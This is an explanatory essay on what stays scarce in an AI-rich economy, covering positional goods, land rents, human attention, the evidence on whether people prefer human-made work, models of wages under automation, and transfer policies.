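Moving industry into space would avoid heating Earth. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and machines in orbit could radiate their waste heat directly into space. But energy use growing by 30% a year would reach the sun's entire output about 80 years after it had equalled the sunlight Earth absorbs. Any power sent back to Earth would still turn into heat there when people used it. Computing is better suited to space than most industries because its results can return as radio signals. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

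## What would stay scarce in a very rich economy?

Even an economy with unlimited energy and materials couldn't give everyone a home on the same street or an hour with the same doctor. How much that matters depends on what people want once they have plenty of food, clothes and machines, a question economists were asking long before AI.

### Keynes's two predictions

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year, and the prediction proved roughly right for Britain and the United States. Keynes concluded that, without major wars or a large rise in population, humanity could solve or nearly solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He thought people would still want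 some work, and suggested sharing the remaining work through a fifteen-hour week.

Full-time jobs still usually take 35 to 40 hours a week. A worker who earns five times the average 1930 income in 37 hours could work 15 hours at the same hourly pay and still earn twice the 1930 average, but few people choose this and few employers offer it. One reason is that people now want things that didn't exist in 1930, such as antibiotics and cheap flights. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, published by Project Syndicate, adds that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. That may explain why a cleaner can't afford to work less, but not why highly paid people often work the longest hours. People have also taken some of their extra free time as longer education and retirement.

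Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting such needs puts them above others. He expected rich societies to satisfy absolute needs, but wrote that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because the standard rises with everyone's income. A society can therefore have more than enough basic goods and still face scarcity.

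### What more production can't supply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional good" for something whose value depends on others not having it. A university degree helps someone get a sought-after job if other applicants don't have one. Once every applicant has one, employers can ask for a second degree, and everyone studies longer for the same jobs.

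In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested whether people want things more when others can't have them. They offered participants a custom T-shirt and announced that they would bar some people, chosen at random, from buying it. Those who could still buy it offered nearly 50% more than people in a group without exclusion. In another experiment, 100 people stated what they would pay for an art print. The median was 50% higher if only 60 of them, again chosen at random, would have the chance to buy. T-shirts and prints are cheap, so these results don't show how much of a large income people would spend on exclusivity. But producing more can't satisfy this kind of demand, because wider availability lowers the value.

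Well-placed land would also stay scarce. People may want a house by the sea just because they like the sea, but there is only so much coast. Cities can build upwards, and faster trains can bring more land within reach, but neither can give everyone a home overlooking the same park.

Human attention would stay scarce because the number of people limits its supply. However rich the world becomes, the average adult can't have more than one full-time human helper. Teachers and performers can serve many people at once, but each person then gets less of their attention.

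### Do people pay more for human work?

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that AI will shift spending towards a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a person provided them. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality as well as art. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a doctor's job could belong to this sector even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient.

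Imas's historical model is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. People can eat only so much, so as they became richer they spent more on other things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between industries to rising incomes. Changes in relative prices, the cause of Baumol's cost disease, explain about a quarter. The richest fifth of American households already spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

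The experimental evidence that people value human involvement is mixed. When Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, exclusivity (one copy instead of many) added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to that of AI-made ones. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists studies in which people rated the same paintings, music or headlines lower when told a machine had made them. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes the same reaction among listeners who had enjoyed the songs.

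But people don't have to give anything up to rate a story poorly. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson showed 654 people a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The AI label lowered people's opinion of the story but didn't change how long they spent reading it or how much they would pay to finish it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. People designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and their games competed with ones for which another AI gave the instructions. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Games by professionals in creative industries also did worse than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game didn't help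 the humans. The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, and that small drop could easily be chance.

These results are strong evidence against a human premium for cheap, anonymous digital products. They are much weaker evidence about care or teaching, and none of the experiments involved a choice between a human nurse and a robot. Buyers played for about a minute and never met the designer, and an AI had written the code for every game.

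Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on growth under transformative AI, objects more broadly to Imas's forecast. He told Patel to imagine asking a Mongolian of the distant past what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. That person might have said that people would tire of yurts, yogurt and horses and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) cites the record 159 million people at Live Nation concerts in 2025 as a sign that live events are gaining value. But the company's revenue of about $25 billion, much of it from abroad, was less than 0.1% of American GDP.

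Trammell's argument is a good reason not to predict future spending from what rich people buy today. But singers are a poor proxy for nurses and teachers. Imas notes that nearly 50 million Americans work in care, education, hospitality and similar jobs. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that it will remain substantial.

### When goods become cheap and land doesn't

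Suppose a city has a fixed amount of land, and the average household spends £30,000 a year on manufactured goods and £10,000 on renting land. Automation then cuts the price of goods to a tenth, while total spending stays at £40,000 per household. Let r be the new rent as a multiple of the old one, and σ the elasticity of substitution, this time between goods and land. Then

r + 3 × 0.1^(1−σ) × r^σ = 4

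In units of £10,000, the terms are spending on land, spending on goods and total spending.

| | Rent per household | Land's share of spending | Goods per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £10,000 | 25% | 1 |
| After, σ = 0.5 (goods replace land poorly) | £25,000 | 62.5% | 5 times as many |
| After, σ = 1 | £10,000 | 25% | 10 times as many |
| After, σ = 2 (goods replace land easily) | £3,500 | 9% | 12 times as many |

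With σ at 0.5, the household could buy its old goods for £3,000 and have £27,000 left over. But its neighbours have the same extra money and want the same land, so their bids raise the household's rent by £15,000, to two and a half times what it paid before for the same land. The household spends the other £12,000 on more goods.

Rents don't have to rise, as the other rows show. Taller buildings, faster transport and good virtual meetings make goods a better substitute for a central location. If AI did most office work, people would also have less reason to live near offices. But in many rich countries, urban land has become much more expensive since the mid-twentieth century, while manufactured goods have become cheaper. That fits the σ = 0.5 case better than the others, although building restrictions and growing populations also raised land prices.

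### What happens to wages

Higher rents move money from tenants to landowners, so their effect on a household depends on what it owns and earns. In Restrepo's model, where computers can do any job given enough computing power, nobody pays a worker more than a computer would cost to do the same work. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant costs £20,000 a year, an accountant can't earn more than £20,000. People in jobs that firms don't automate earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

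Wages stay above zero because computing power is also scarce, but they no longer keep up with output. In the equation given earlier, Y = A × (Q + H), labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). That share is 9% when the economy has 10 times the computing power needed to replace all human work, and 0.1% when it has 1,000 times the computing power needed. Nearly all the rest goes to whoever owns the computers.

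Workers could still earn a good income even if wages were a tiny share of a huge economy. If AI also does research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise as fast as technology improves. For example, if computing power grew by 30% a year and β, a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, were 3, wages would grow by about 10% a year and output by about 40%.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in that zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of robot factories and data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and land rents together would rise in any case. Wages alone could still fall,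 however, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes wages as the result of a race between automation and investment in machines. Automation lowers pay by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while investment raises it by making those tasks more valuable. The paper simulates four versions of this race.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
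|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI within 20 years | All tasks | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI within 5 years | All tasks | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The recovery in the last scenario resembles Allen's account of Engels' pause, in which wages caught up once the capital stock did. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Technology doesn't otherwise improve in these simulations. If AI also automates research, the returns to all inputs rise, including labor.

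They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. Unlike Imas's relational sector, these jobs don't depend on customers preferring a human, because the law could require one.

### Owners and tenants

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit. In the past, a hammer was worth little without a worker to use it, so when rich people saved and bought more hammers, workers became more valuable and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality. Suppose two families each own £1 million that earns 10% a year, and one spends all of its returns while the other saves half. After 50 years, the first family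 still has £1 million and the second has about £11.5 million, with no rise in wages to narrow the gap.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) points out that this argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital. But workers can lose out even if wealth doesn't compound for generations.

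In the city where σ is 0.5, half of the households own all the land and the other half rent. Every household starts with an income of £40,000. Automation then cuts the tenants' wages to £10,000. Since total income hasn't changed, each landowning household now has £70,000. Average living standards in the city are two and a half times what they were, but a tenant household can afford only a quarter of the land it used to rent, along with 25% more goods. By the equation's measure of living standards, tenants are more than a third worse off and owners are more than four times better off.

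The world already produces enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry because they are too poor to buy it or because war keeps it from reaching them.

### Would modest transfers be enough?

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving "a small sliver" of the rising output to workers whose labour has lost value. Wages are about 60% of income today. If output rose tenfold, replacing all of today's wages would take only 6% of it. Output would grow that much in about 9 years at 30% a year, 24 years at 10%, or 116 years at 2%.

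In the city example, goods are cheaper, so a tenant household needs only £16,000 to be as well off as before, though with less land and more goods. Topping up tenants' wages by £6,000 would cost 7.5% of total income. To afford their old homes as well as their old goods, tenants would need £28,000, and the transfers would cost 22.5% of total income. Landowners would still have £52,000 each, more than they started with. A tax on land rents would be a good way to fund the transfers, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

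Falling prices and transfers could protect everyone in a rich enough economy, but the transfers would be modest only if people accepted less of what has stayed scarce. The transfers would also have to arrive in time. Patel raised the possibility that AI could displace many workers before it creates enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell considers this possible but unlikely, since technology that could replace so many people should also make output grow very fast. Imas worries about slower displacement, like the automation of telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, when many operators ended up in worse-paid work and no emergency forced governments to act.

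Imas also thinks relying on a government payment is dangerous, because a later government could stop it. Giving everyone shares in companies would provide firmer property rights, but somebody would have to choose the right companies, and the returns would take time to arrive. Either policy is harder for poor countries that own little of the AI industry and can't tax its firms.

### What "post-scarcity" can mean

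If "post-scarcity" means that nothing anyone wants has a price, no amount of production can achieve it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects land, energy, human attention, care and positional goods to remain limited after AGI. Better technology may ease some of these limits, but it can't give everyone a positional good such as the best seat in a theater.

Hassabis's "post-scarcity world" makes more sense as a claim about necessities, or what Keynes called absolute needs. Everyone could have enough food, medicine, heating and decent housing while homes in the best locations still went to the highest bidders. Housing is the hardest of these necessities to make cheap, because people need it in particular places. For everyone to have these necessities, the economy must produce enough of them, and each person must have wages, property or a dependable transfer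 to pay for whatever still has a price.
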